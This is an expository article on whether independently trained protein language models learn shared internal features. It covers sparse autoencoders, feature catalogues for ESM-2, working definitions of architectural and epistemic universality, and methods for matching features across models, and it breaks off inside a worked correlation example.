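# Do independently trained protein language models learn the same features?

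## Protein language models and their internal features

Protein language models are neural networks that learn to predict amino acids in protein sequences. Biologists use them to predict how a protein folds, to estimate whether a mutation will damage it, and to design new proteins. Several groups have built such models separately, with different network designs, training tasks and collections of sequences. Whether these models learn the same internal features is an open question. If they do, the reason could be the proteins themselves, or the networks and how they are trained.

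### Proteins, families and coevolution

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one per amino acid. For example, the precursor of human insulin begins MALWMRLLPLLA. Each position in the chain is called a residue. Most chains fold into a compact three-dimensional shape, called the fold, in which residues far apart in the string can touch. One example is the beta barrel, a sheet of strands rolled into a closed tube. Some bacterial proteins have this fold and let nutrients cross the outer membrane through the tube.

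A protein family is a group of proteins with related sequences and usually related functions, such as the protein kinases, which are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Family members resemble each other because they descend from a common ancestor, and this kind of similarity is called homology. For example, haemoglobin in the blood and myoglobin in muscle both bind oxygen and descend from one ancestral globin.

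The sequences of homologous proteins also contain evidence of their shared shape. Suppose a positively charged residue at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 57. A mutation that flips one charge weakens the contact, and a later mutation that flips the other restores it, so the two positions tend to change together across the family. This is called coevolution, and biologists were using it to work out which residues touch before protein language models existed.

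### How the models learn

The training method for protein language models comes from language models for text. The review *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop: hide part of a sequence, have the model predict it, compare the prediction with the true amino acids, adjust the model to reduce the error, and repeat over millions of sequences. The sequences don't need labels. The method has two common versions, and the start of the insulin precursor can illustrate both.

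In masked training the model sees the sequence with gaps, for instance MAL_MRLL_LLA, and gives each of the twenty amino acids a probability at each gap. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \text{all visible residues})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_i$ the true amino acid at position $i$. If the model gives W (tryptophan) a probability of 0.1 at the first gap, that gap adds $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss; a probability of 0.5 would add only 0.7. In ESM-2, one of the models described below, the hidden share is about 15 per cent of residues, according to Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*.

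In left-to-right training, also called autoregressive, the model sees MAL and predicts W, then sees MALW and predicts M, and so on to the end of the chain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{left-to-right}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

An autoregressive model can generate new proteins one amino acid at a time. Its representation of a residue depends only on that residue and what comes before it, whereas a masked model's representation also depends on what comes after.

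Knowledge of proteins helps a model with either task. The insulin precursor begins with a signal peptide, a greasy stretch rich in leucine (L) that directs the protein out of the cell. A model that recognises signal peptides will put most of its probability on greasy amino acids in both gaps of the masked example. It will do fairly well at the first gap, where the answer is tryptophan (W), and worse at the second, where the answer is proline (P). Such a model learns to represent signal peptides because doing so improves its predictions, although the loss has no term for them.

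Six models recur in the comparisons between networks. ESM-2, which Meta AI released in 2022, is trained to predict masked amino acids and comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). ESM-3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, takes symbols for structure and function as input alongside the amino acids. Cai and colleagues put its training data at about 771 billion tokens, or units of input. ESM C, from the same company, uses only sequences and mainly produces representations for other programs. ProtT5, from Burkhard Rost's laboratory in Munich, adapts a design for text in which one half of the network reads a damaged sequence and the other half writes the repair. RITA is a family of autoregressive, or left-to-right, models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger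 and Ferruz, 2025) classes ProtGPT2 as autoregressive too, but ProtGPT2 reads chunks of several amino acids, while the other five models read single ones. The three ESM models share a lineage, so the six models are not all independent of one another.

All six models were trained at least partly on UniRef, a set of databases that groups known protein sequences by similarity. UniRef100 merges identical sequences, UniRef90 clusters sequences that are at least 90 per cent identical, and UniRef50 does the same at 50 per cent. Many entries are near-copies from close evolutionary relatives, so without clustering a model would be trained on some families thousands of times. Cai and colleagues point out that even after clustering, the sequences are concentrated in a few well-studied branches of life.

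### Embeddings and features

A network of this kind works in layers. In the smallest ESM-2, which has six, each residue enters as a vector of 320 numbers. Each layer updates every vector using information from the others, and the network turns the final vectors into probabilities. In the insulin precursor, the L at position 3 and the L at position 7 start with the same vector but end with different ones because their surroundings differ. A residue's embedding at a given layer is its vector after that layer, and averaging these embeddings over all residues gives one embedding for the whole protein. Cai and colleagues note that proteins with similar structure or function tend to lie close together in ESM-2's embedding space, even when their sequences have diverged.

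People can't read an embedding directly, so researchers usually assume that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. For example, a model would represent a residue as zinc-binding by adding a certain vector to its embedding, and would add a larger multiple of that vector to represent the property more strongly. *The Geometry of Concepts*, a study of language models for text, uses "features" in this sense, for vectors in a model's activation space that people can interpret as concepts.

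Most features do not have their own neuron, which here means one of the 320 numbers. A 320-dimensional space can hold at most 320 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Any one residue also has only a few of the properties that proteins can have. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, with some overlap between them. Researchers call this superposition.

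An invented model with two neurons shows the effect. Let it represent three features by three directions, 120 degrees apart:

- zinc-binding: $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$
- membrane-spanning: $d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$
- disulfide-bonded: $d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$

A residue that binds zinc with strength 2 has the embedding $(2, 0)$. One that spans the membrane with strength 2 has $(-1, 1.73)$, and one in a disulfide bond, a link between two cysteines, has $(-1, -1.73)$. The first neuron responds to all three features, and its value is $-1$ for both the membrane residue and the bonded cysteine, so it can't distinguish them. The direction of the full embedding is different for each of the three features.

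### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, small network that tries to recover such directions from the embeddings alone. Researchers freeze the protein model, collect embeddings from one layer over many proteins, and train the SAE to rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few features from a long list, its dictionary. In the standard version an encoder computes how active each feature is,

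$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

where $x$ is the embedding and ReLU replaces negative values by zero. A decoder then rebuilds the embedding from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. The matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ and the directions $d_i$ are what the SAE learns. Training minimises

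$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activation, so the loss is lowest when the SAE reconstructs each embedding well with little total activation. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Suppose that the SAE for the two-neuron model has found the right three directions, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has all offsets at zero. For the zinc-binding residue, $x = (2, 0)$, the encoder computes $d_1 \cdot x = 2$, $d_2 \cdot x = -1$ and $d_3 \cdot x = -1$. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives $f = (2, 0, 0)$. Only one feature is active, and the reconstruction is perfect. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.2. The activations $(3, 1, 1)$ would reconstruct $(2, 0)$ equally well, but the loss would be 0.5. The sparsity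 term therefore favours the solution with one active feature, which is the one a biologist would want.

The method has limits even in this toy example, because superposition works well only when few features are active at once. A residue that both binds zinc and spans the membrane, with both features at strength 2, has the embedding $(1, 1.73)$. The encoder returns $f = (1, 1, 0)$, which identifies the right two features but at half their strength, and the reconstruction error is 1.

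In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) ran 5 million random UniRef50 sequences through the smallest ESM-2 model and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that expand the 320 neurons at each of its six layers into 10,240 features.

### What the features of ESM-2 look like

To test whether these features are meaningful, Simon and Zou compared them with annotations in Swiss-Prot, the human-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. They took 433 concepts from its entries, such as active sites, zinc fingers and kinase domains, each marked on particular residues, and checked whether each feature was active where a concept applied. They scored each pairing of feature and concept with F1, which combines precision (how often the concept applies where the feature is active) with recall (how much of the concept the feature covers).

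Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if a feature was active anywhere in it, because counting recall residue by residue can understate how well a feature detects domains. For example, one feature is active on just two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of residues long. It made no errors on the 45 such domains in the test set, but its recall was only 0.011 when counted by residue, compared with 1.0 when counted by domain.

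With this measure and a threshold of F1 above 0.5, up to 2,548 SAE features per layer matched a concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons per layer did so, covering 15 concepts. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,309 features for an otherwise identical comparison. The contrast is large with either figure, but it is smaller as a proportion, because an SAE layer has 32 times as many features as the model layer has neurons. About 25 per cent of the features (2,548 of 10,240) matched a concept, compared with 14 per cent of the neurons (46 of 320). Simon and Zou also trained twenty SAEs per layer and kept the one that fitted the concepts best, which favours the SAEs. The stronger evidence for superposition is that SAE features covered a much wider range of concepts, and that none matched any concept after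 the model's weights were shuffled.

Feature 939 of the fourth layer is active on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short pattern that holds a metal ion in a family of enzymes. Feature 1503 picks out the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, a class of bacterial transport proteins, with an F1 of 0.998, and two features with similar directions respond to beta barrels more broadly. Three others are active around the binding site of protein kinases, each on a slightly different part of it. The SAE therefore has at least three features for what a database labels as one concept, "kinase binding site", and two models could both represent that concept without sharing any of the three.

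Some features also revealed missing annotations in the database. One protein activated feature 939 strongly but had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro, a database that pools annotations from several sources, confirmed that the protein has the motif. Reviewers of the *InterPLM* preprint, whose comments appear beside the revised abstract, replied that an ordinary search for similar sequences would probably have found such missing annotations too. Their objection applies beyond this protein, because a feature that detects a family by its resemblance to known members records homology and need not represent what the enzyme does.

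A match between a feature and a label shows only correlation, so Simon and Zou also changed features' activations directly. Collagen repeats the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features follow this pattern. When they increased these features' activations at one glycine in a short sequence, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a masked position three positions later. Features that respond to glycine without following the pattern changed the prediction only at the position where they were increased. At least some features therefore play a part in the model's computation, although Simon and Zou tested only a few simple sequences.

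Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained SAEs on ESM-2 and sorted the features by how widely they apply. They concluded that the model represents a protein by combining generic features, which occur across many families, with features specific to one family. This distinction matters when comparing models because a generic feature, such as a helix boundary, could be useful to every protein model, while a family-specific feature is useful only in proportion to how often the family appears in the training data. Adams and colleagues also fitted linear predictors to the feature activations and recovered known sequence determinants of a protein's heat stability and location in the cell.

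Other groups have extended the method. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, linked features of ESM-2 to protein families and to standard terms for protein function. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studied the larger 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which underlies the structure predictor ESMFold, and used nested SAEs that arrange features from coarse to fine. According to the revised abstract of *InterPLM*, the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 captures substantially more interpretable concepts than the 8-million-parameter one, so two models can apparently differ in their features simply because one is smaller.

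However, most features have no label. Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for less than a fifth of the features in Simon and Zou's SAEs across layers. This is partly because the catalogues are sparse. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that, as of 2025, the main eukaryotic database had only about 350 curated entries for motifs, the short conserved patterns at functional sites.

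In 2026, Setlur and colleagues tried to describe the remaining features without relying on catalogues, by testing whether the local shape of the protein chain predicts where a feature is active. For each residue, they took the surrounding 21-residue window from AlphaFold's predicted structure and summarised its shape in 44 numbers, including measures of curvature, torsion and contacts. They trained a classifier for each feature, then shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times to estimate the score expected by chance. In the fourth layer of the smallest ESM-2, shape predicted activity better than chance for 93 per cent of features, compared with 78 per cent for sequence motifs and 61 per cent for residue-level InterPro labels. Shape also distinguished features that share a database label, much as the three kinase features differ.

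Those percentages need careful interpretation because beating chance is easy when a feature is active on about 1 per cent of residues and a random classifier scores around 0.01. Setlur and colleagues warn that significance does not measure predictive strength. The 44 numbers also include the rough amino acid composition of the window, so the "shape" they describe is partly chemistry. The intervention is stronger evidence, because when Setlur and colleagues removed features with a geometric description, the model's predicted map of touching residues shifted in the direction of that description.

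*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, checked SAE features against deep mutational scanning, in which biologists make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each still works. Proteins lost more function when a mutation pushed a labelled feature below its normal activation at more positions. The SAEs were not trained on the laboratory data, so these features track something that matters to the protein's function.

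SAE features may be imperfect units of comparison for two reasons. First, Liu, Lei and colleagues argue in *ProtSAE* that a single SAE feature can still mix several concepts, which is the problem SAEs are meant to fix in neurons. Second, some properties may not be represented as directions. A forum post on ESM C, *weird features in protein llms the gram lens*, compared the embeddings of residues along a protein and found that an alpha helix, a corkscrew shape common in protein folds, appeared as a repeating pattern of similarity between residues. An SAE would split such a pattern into several features, each capturing part of it. This is one person's observation on one model, but it is a reason to doubt that a dictionary of directions captures everything a model represents.

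### The question of universality

Researchers were asking whether separate networks learn the same features before protein language models existed. In 2015 Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and co-authors published a study of what they called convergent learning. They trained several image-recognition networks of the same design on the same pictures, starting each from different random weights, and paired neurons across networks when their responses were correlated. Some neurons had a close counterpart in every network and others had none. In some cases a group of neurons in one network represented the same information as a group in another, although no single pair matched. One would expect this if the networks shared a set of directions but their neurons were aligned differently with those directions.

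In *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on the inner workings of image networks, Chris Olah and co-authors proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that features connect into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called the last claim universality. Their evidence for universality was a handful of early-layer features, such as curve detectors, found in several well-known image networks, and they presented the claim as a speculation to test.

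Feature 1503 in ESM-2 responds to the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors. ProtT5 and RITA either contain a direction that responds to the same residues, detect those barrels in another way, or do not distinguish them at all. The catalogues by Simon and Zou, Adams and colleagues, and Setlur and colleagues do not show which is true, because they contain only features from ESM-2.

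## Two kinds of universality and what makes training independent

Suppose that ProtT5 and RITA both turn out to contain a direction for the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, as ESM-2 does. This would directly support the conclusion that networks of this kind regularly learn the feature. It would not be enough to show that modeling proteins well requires the feature, because all three models learned from overlapping collections of natural sequences.

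### Working definitions

Call the weaker claim architectural universality and the stronger one epistemic universality. These are working definitions, since neither term is standard in the literature.

Architectural universality means that the same features recur across networks of the kinds people build and train, whatever the reason. To make this exact, one has to name the class of networks, $K$, and decide what counts as the same feature. Let $m(\phi, N)$ be the best match between a feature $\phi$ and any feature of network $N$, measured on proteins outside the training data. Then $\phi$ is architecturally universal in $K$ if

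$$\Pr_{N \in K}\big[\,m(\phi, N) \ge \tau\,\big] \ge q$$

where $\tau$ is a match well above chance and $q$ is the required share of networks. If five of six models contain the barrel feature, it passes at $q = 0.8$ and fails at $q = 0.9$. The result also depends on $K$, because a feature could recur in every masked model and in no left-to-right model.

Epistemic universality means that any competent learner about proteins would need the feature, because it tracks something real about them. This has two parts. The feature must correspond to a property $P$ that proteins have regardless of how people collect and record their sequences. In addition, every possible learner $L$, whatever its design and data, must represent $P$ once it reaches some level of competence $c$:

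$$\text{competence}(L) \ge c \;\Rightarrow\; L \text{ represents } P$$

A property can meet the first condition and fail the second. The forces that fold a protein are real, for example, but Cai and colleagues point out that a model can predict protein structures accurately without having learned the physical and chemical basis of folding.

The definition also depends on what the learner is competent at. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) note that networks trained to recognise dog breeds and networks trained to detect tumours pick up different image features, and that neither kind is a worse model of the world. They argue that systems share representations where their data, goals and ways of sensing overlap, and they reject the view that all capable systems converge on one best representation of reality. We can accept much of this and still use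 the definition if we fix the task, which here is to predict the shape of any chain of amino acids and what it does in a cell.

The word "architectural" can describe either where a feature recurs or why it recurs. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares text models of two designs, the transformer and Mamba, and uses "cross architectural universality" for features that recur across both. The working definition follows that usage. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) treat architecture as a possible cause. They ask whether vision networks resemble the brain because the two share architectural constraints and task objectives, or because both learn universal features of natural images. Their question closely resembles the distinction between architectural and epistemic universality, although they use other terms.

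A feature counts as architecturally universal in $K$ even if it recurs only because every network in $K$ is a transformer, or because all proteins obey the same physics. Even recurrence across very different designs has more than one possible explanation. *When Representations Align* derives a mathematical theory of how large, flexible networks of different designs can learn similar representations, so the common cause may be the learning process and the dataset.

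### Cases that separate the two

Neither kind of universality implies the other. The table shows where six cases would likely fall, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| | Any competent learner would need it | A competent learner could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs across current models | Periodicity of a helix; catalytic motif (uncertain) | Feature tied to the start token; first methionine (uncertain) |
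| Does not recur across current models | Real property that every current model is too weak to learn | Purification tag in solved structures (depends on $K$) |

The periodicity of a helix is the easiest to classify. An alpha helix completes a turn every 3.6 residues, so residues three or four positions apart lie on the same side. If that side faces the greasy interior of the protein, greasy amino acids tend to recur at the same spacing. The backbone chemistry that all proteins share sets the length of the turn, and a system that learns to predict protein shapes would have to represent it somehow.

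A feature can recur across models without reflecting anything real about proteins. For example, software adds a symbol called a start token to mark the beginning of a chain. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes start and end tokens in ESM-3. A feature that is active only on the start token could recur in every model that uses one, even though it doesn't describe any amino acid.

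The opposite case is a real property that all current models miss. It is hard to give an example, because we would need some other way of knowing that competent learners need the property. Contacts between residues suggest what one might look like. Hayes and colleagues took each model's most confident contact predictions for proteins outside the training set and measured the share that were right. It was 0.76 for the ESM-3 model with 1.4 billion parameters, 0.82 for the 7-billion model and 0.85 for the 98-billion model. The contacts that only the largest model found were real before anyone trained it, and some of those it still misses may depend on properties that no current model represents.

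How to classify the purification tag depends on the choice of $K$. Experimenters often attach six histidines in a row to a protein so that it sticks to a nickel column, which separates it from everything else in the cell. The tag can stay in the sequence they deposit with the solved structure. ESM-3's training data include chains from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures, while RITA's come only from UniRef100. A tag feature might therefore recur among models trained on solved structures and be missing from most others. Natural proteins don't need the tag in either case.

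The first methionine is a harder case. Cells start almost every protein with methionine, and databases usually list the chain as the gene encodes it. However, cells often remove that methionine later. Mature insulin lacks it, for example, because the cell cuts off the whole signal peptide. The first methionine therefore matters to a learner concerned with how cells make proteins, but one concerned with how proteins fold and work could ignore it. Hesslow, Zanichelli and colleagues (2022) trained RITA on every sequence and also on its reverse, where the methionine comes last. RITA may therefore represent the methionine in a way that does not match the corresponding feature in ESM-2, even though both track the same fact.

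The catalytic motif is the hardest of the six. Simon and Zou, for example, found a feature for the metal-binding Nudix box. A learner that predicts what enzymes do would need the box's chemistry, but the particular string of letters is partly inherited from the family's common ancestor, and evolution can reach the same chemistry with a different string. The digestive enzyme chymotrypsin and the bacterial enzyme subtilisin use the same three catalytic residues in the same spatial arrangement, but the residues come in a different order along the two chains, and the folds are unrelated. A competent learner would need the arrangement but could do without either family's string. Within one family the string and the arrangement occur together, so it is often impossible to tell from the proteins that activate a feature which of the two it tracks.

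### A learner trained only on simulations

A thought experiment about a learner that has never received a natural sequence helps with the hard cases. A program generates random chains of amino acids, computes the forces between their atoms in water, and simulates each chain as it folds or fails to fold. The learner has to predict each chain's shape and motion from its sequence. Because the chains are randomly generated, they have no common ancestors, belong to no protein families and come from no database.

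This learner would need to represent that helices are periodic, that greasy residues pack together away from water, and that opposite charges attract. It would have no basis for predicting methionine at the start of a chain or six histidines at the end. It might have a feature for beta barrels in general, but not one for the TonB-dependent receptors as a family.

The simulation data would also lack coevolution, although it would still contain the contacts that cause it. The simulation learner would have to work out those contacts from the forces, while other models can infer them from a family's sequences. If both kinds of model represented the same contact, shared ancestry in the training data could not explain the agreement. Bosch and colleagues give a similar example from animals, in which echolocation, vision and touch supply very different information but can all indicate a solid object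 in the way.

A missing feature would be less informative, because being good at folding is only part of being competent about proteins. Standard folding simulations keep chemical bonds fixed, so no reaction ever happens and the learner gains nothing by representing catalysis. Signal peptides matter only in a cell that has the machinery to export proteins. Features for catalysis and signal peptides would probably be absent even though both are real, so the experiment could support a claim of epistemic universality much more easily than it could refute one.

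Keeping such a learner free of natural proteins is also difficult. Random chains rarely fold into a stable shape, so its designers would have to look for chains that do. If they used a model trained on natural proteins to propose those chains, they would reintroduce evolutionary history. The training of ESM-3 shows how this can happen. Hayes and colleagues used a separate network to generate new sequences for protein structures, and these replaced the original sequences in half of the examples that paired a sequence with a structure. The new sequences were artificial, but the structures came from databases of natural proteins, so the examples still reflected which shapes occur in nature.

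The simulation would be imperfect. *An Ontology of Representations*, a forum post that criticises strong claims of convergence, argues that every dataset passes through human instruments, choices and theories, so even a very broad one gives no direct access to reality. This applies to a folding program, because its force formulas are approximations that researchers tune partly to measurements. If the formulas made helices slightly too stable, every learner trained with that program would acquire the same error. Still, there is little reason to expect errors in a force formula to match biases in a sequence database, so neither would easily explain agreement between the two kinds of learner.

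### What two models can have in common

Existing protein language models all learn from natural sequences, so how independent they are depends on what else they share. Anything two models share could cause their agreement.

Separately trained models nearly always differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, reports that two transformers trained on identical tasks from different seeds computed the same function, but their internal spaces differed by what looked like a random rotation. The researcher asks readers to scrutinise the claim that the rotation is random. If the claim is right, the seed changes the coordinates in which a network represents things but not the function it computes. Retraining with a new seed can show that a feature was not an accident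 of one run, but the runs still share every other cause that could have produced it.

Architecture and objective are difficult to separate, because a left-to-right task like RITA's requires a network that cannot use later residues. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compares SAE features from ESM-2 and RITA at nine matched depths and finds that ESM-2's are more structurally local at every depth. The two models also differ in their data and developers, so this comparison alone doesn't show that reading direction causes the difference.

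Tokenisation divides a sequence into units. Hesslow and colleagues chose single amino acids for RITA partly because, with longer units, one substitution can change the number of units. A tokeniser might keep MALW as one unit but split MAGW into MA and GW. Models that divide sequences differently are more independent but harder to compare, because a feature for a single residue in one model may have no corresponding position in the other.

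A model's inputs can include human knowledge. Hayes and colleagues gave ESM-3 InterPro labels for individual residues, from a list of nearly 1,500, and also trained it to predict them. ESM-2 receives only amino acids. If a feature of ESM-3 matches an InterPro category, that may be because the model was trained to predict that category.

Differences in training data can be smaller than the names of the databases suggest. NVIDIA's *UniProt Dataset* explains that UniRef50 derives from UniRef90, which derives from UniRef100. A model trained on UniRef50 and another trained on UniRef100 therefore learn from many of the same proteins, but in different proportions. *recAMPLIFY* (2026), which describes a new set of protein models, reports an argument that clustering at 50 per cent distorts the natural distribution, both because it discards information about cluster size and because UniRef50 has a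 higher proportion of fragments and hypothetical proteins.

Finally, models can share developers and code. Teams reuse their own software, settings and habits, and these rarely appear in a description of the model.

### How the main models differ

All six models in the table are transformers, and each pair differs in seed.

| Model | Direction and training task | Units and inputs | Training data | Developers |
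|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Both directions; restores masked residues, about 15% | Single amino acids | UniRef50 and UniRef90 | Meta AI |
| ESM-3 | Both directions; restores masked sequence, structure and function | Single amino acids, plus structure and function | UniRef, MGnify, JGI, antibodies; solved and predicted structures | EvolutionaryScale |
| ESM C | Both directions; restores masked residues | Single amino acids | UniRef, MGnify, JGI | EvolutionaryScale; now at Biohub |
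| ProtT5 | Encoder reads both directions, decoder writes the repair; 15% of residues | Single amino acids | BFD, then UniRef50 | Munich-led team |
| RITA | One direction; predicts the next residue, on forward and reversed sequences | Single amino acids | UniRef100 | LightOn, Oxford, Harvard |
| ProtGPT2 | One direction; predicts the next chunk | Chunks of several amino acids | UniRef50 | Bayreuth |

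MGnify and JGI supply mainly metagenomic sequences, which researchers obtain by sequencing all the DNA in a sample of soil, water or another environment. BFD combines such sequences with UniProt.

Steenwyk's *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* reports that 78 per cent of features converge between ESM-2 and ESM-3 and calls the two models "architecturally distinct". ESM-3 does differ from ESM-2 in having a layer that processes three-dimensional coordinates and a training task that covers structure and function as well as sequence. But the models are closely related. Seven of the ESM-2 paper's 15 authors are among the 25 that Hayes and colleagues list for ESM-3. One of them is Alexander Rives, the last author of both papers, whom Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale Launches with ESM3* identifies as EvolutionaryScale's co-founder and chief scientist.

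ESM-2 also influenced the training data of ESM-3. Some of the predicted structures came from the ESM Metagenomic Atlas, which contains predictions from ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2. If ESM-2 represents some shape wrongly, ESMFold may predict it wrongly, and ESM-3 may then learn the mistake. Hayes and colleagues discarded structures with low confidence scores, but those scores come from the predictor, so the filter would miss wrong structures that ESMFold scored highly.

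It is hard to say exactly how much sequence data the two models share. NVIDIA could not obtain ESM-2's original split into training and test sets and had to reconstruct it from a 2024 release. ESM-3 certainly had access to many more proteins, about 2.78 billion natural sequences according to The Decoder. But raw counts can understate the overlap, as the related model ESM C illustrates. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* lists 83 million clusters from UniRef for that model and about 2.4 billion from MGnify and JGI, so UniRef supplied only 3 per cent of the total. Yet metagenomic sequences made up 64 per cent of the training mix in the first stage and 37.5 per cent in the second, which leaves UniRef a much larger share than 3 per cent.

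ProtT5 and RITA differ more from ESM-2. In *ProtTrans*, Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues (2020) first trained ProtT5 on BFD, which had about 2.1 billion proteins when UniRef100 had 216 million, so most of the sequences in that stage were metagenomic. They then continued training on UniRef50, which makes ProtT5's data more like ESM-2's. The task is also similar, because they hid single residues, at a rate of 15 per cent, instead of whole stretches as in the original text model. RITA was trained by a different team on a different task, but its training database, UniRef100, contains the sequences from which the ESM-2 databases derive.

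### Which pairs can test which claim

For architectural universality, ESM-2 and RITA are the most useful pair. They differ in reading direction, task, data weighting and developers, but both read single amino acids, so one can compare them residue by residue. ESM-2 and ProtT5 differ in network and much of their data but have similar tasks. RITA and ProtGPT2 differ in tokenisation, which makes them harder to compare. ESM C and ESM-3 are better than ESM-2 and ESM-3 for testing whether features survive the addition of structure and function within one lineage, because their sequence data and network design are more alike. No pair is enough to establish that a feature recurs across a whole class, and these six models cannot show whether it would recur outside transformers.

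None of these pairs can confirm epistemic universality, because all six models learned from natural sequences. But a pair could count against it. If RITA predicted the properties of TonB-dependent receptors as well as ESM-2 does without a barrel feature in any form, then a competent learner could manage without one. That absence would be hard to establish, since *Towards Universality* warns that SAEs recover only a subset of a model's true features. To support epistemic universality, researchers would need to compare one of these models with a learner trained on data other than natural sequences.

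## How a feature in one model is matched to a feature in another

ESM-2 has a feature for the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors. Researchers can't find out whether RITA has it too by looking for the same direction in RITA's embedding space. The two models' embeddings can differ in length, and even at equal length each network has its own coordinates, as *Features of SAEs are universal* reports for networks that differ only in their seed. Researchers therefore need another way to test whether two features are the same, and the tests they use don't all measure the same thing.

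### Four senses of "the same feature"

In the weakest sense, two models share a feature if one can decode the same property from both, usually with a simple classifier applied to their embeddings. For example, Setlur and colleagues note that researchers can recover maps of touching residues from masked models such as ESM-2. Decoding a property from both models does not require their individual features to match. Suppose model A has one feature for negatively charged residues, while model B has separate features for aspartate and glutamate, the two amino acids with that charge. A classifier can decode the charge from either model, but no single feature in B is active on the same residues as the charge feature in A.

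In a more demanding sense, two features match if they are active on the same residues. Even then they may represent different things. Suppose model A has a feature for the first position of a chain, whatever the amino acid, and model B has one for a methionine at the first position. Most complete chains in the databases begin with methionine, so the two features are active on nearly the same residues. But fragments can begin with any amino acid, and when the first one isn't methionine, only A's feature is active there.

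Researchers can also check whether features span the same subspace, meaning the same line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent within the embedding space. To do this between two networks, they can fit a linear map from A's embeddings to B's and compare A's mapped feature directions with B's. If the fitting data include enough protein fragments that don't start with methionine, A's direction for first positions should not map to B's direction for an initial methionine, although the two features are usually active together.

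Two features match in the strongest sense if they play the same causal role, meaning that changing either one has the same effect on its model's predictions. Corresponding directions do not guarantee this. The collagen features that Simon and Zou tested changed ESM-2's prediction three residues later, and they could also affect the prediction three residues earlier. A collagen feature in RITA could not affect the earlier prediction, even if it spanned exactly the corresponding subspace, because RITA predicts each residue without using later ones.

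Causal comparisons also depend on how finely one divides the network. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) traces the circuits with which ESM-3 and ESM C detect repeated stretches of sequence, and repeats the search with five random seeds. Of the 180 attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between residues) that appeared in any of the five ESM-3 circuits, 149 appeared in at least four. In ESM C, 102 of 124 did. The shares were much lower for single neurons, at 36 per cent in ESM-3 and 18 per cent in ESM C. Within each model, then, the evidence that a part belongs to the circuit is better for heads than for neurons.

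*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines one test of agreement as stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. It proves that some tests can't be ranked this way, because each accepts pairs that the other rejects. The four senses above are likewise only roughly ordered by strength. For example, two groups of features can span the same plane even though no feature in one group closely follows any feature in the other.

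### Matching by correlation

A common way to pair individual features is to test whether they are active on the same residues. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the same proteins through both models. If both read single amino acids, each residue has one embedding in each model.
2. Choose layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 3 of a six-layer network and layer 12 of a 24-layer one.
3. Train an SAE on each chosen layer and record how active every feature is at every residue.
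4. Compute the Pearson correlation between each feature of A and each feature of B.
5. For each feature of A, keep the feature of B with the highest correlation.
6. Count the pair as a match if the correlation exceeds a threshold, for instance 0.7.

For activations $a_i$ and $b_i$ at residue $i$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

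The correlation between two features equals 1 when they rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on scale, so it doesn't matter if one SAE produces larger activations than the other.

The example below uses the six residues CPECGK, a stretch found in many zinc fingers, in which both cysteines (C) bind the zinc ion. The activations are invented.

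| Feature | C | P | E | C | G | K | Correlation with $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (model A) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
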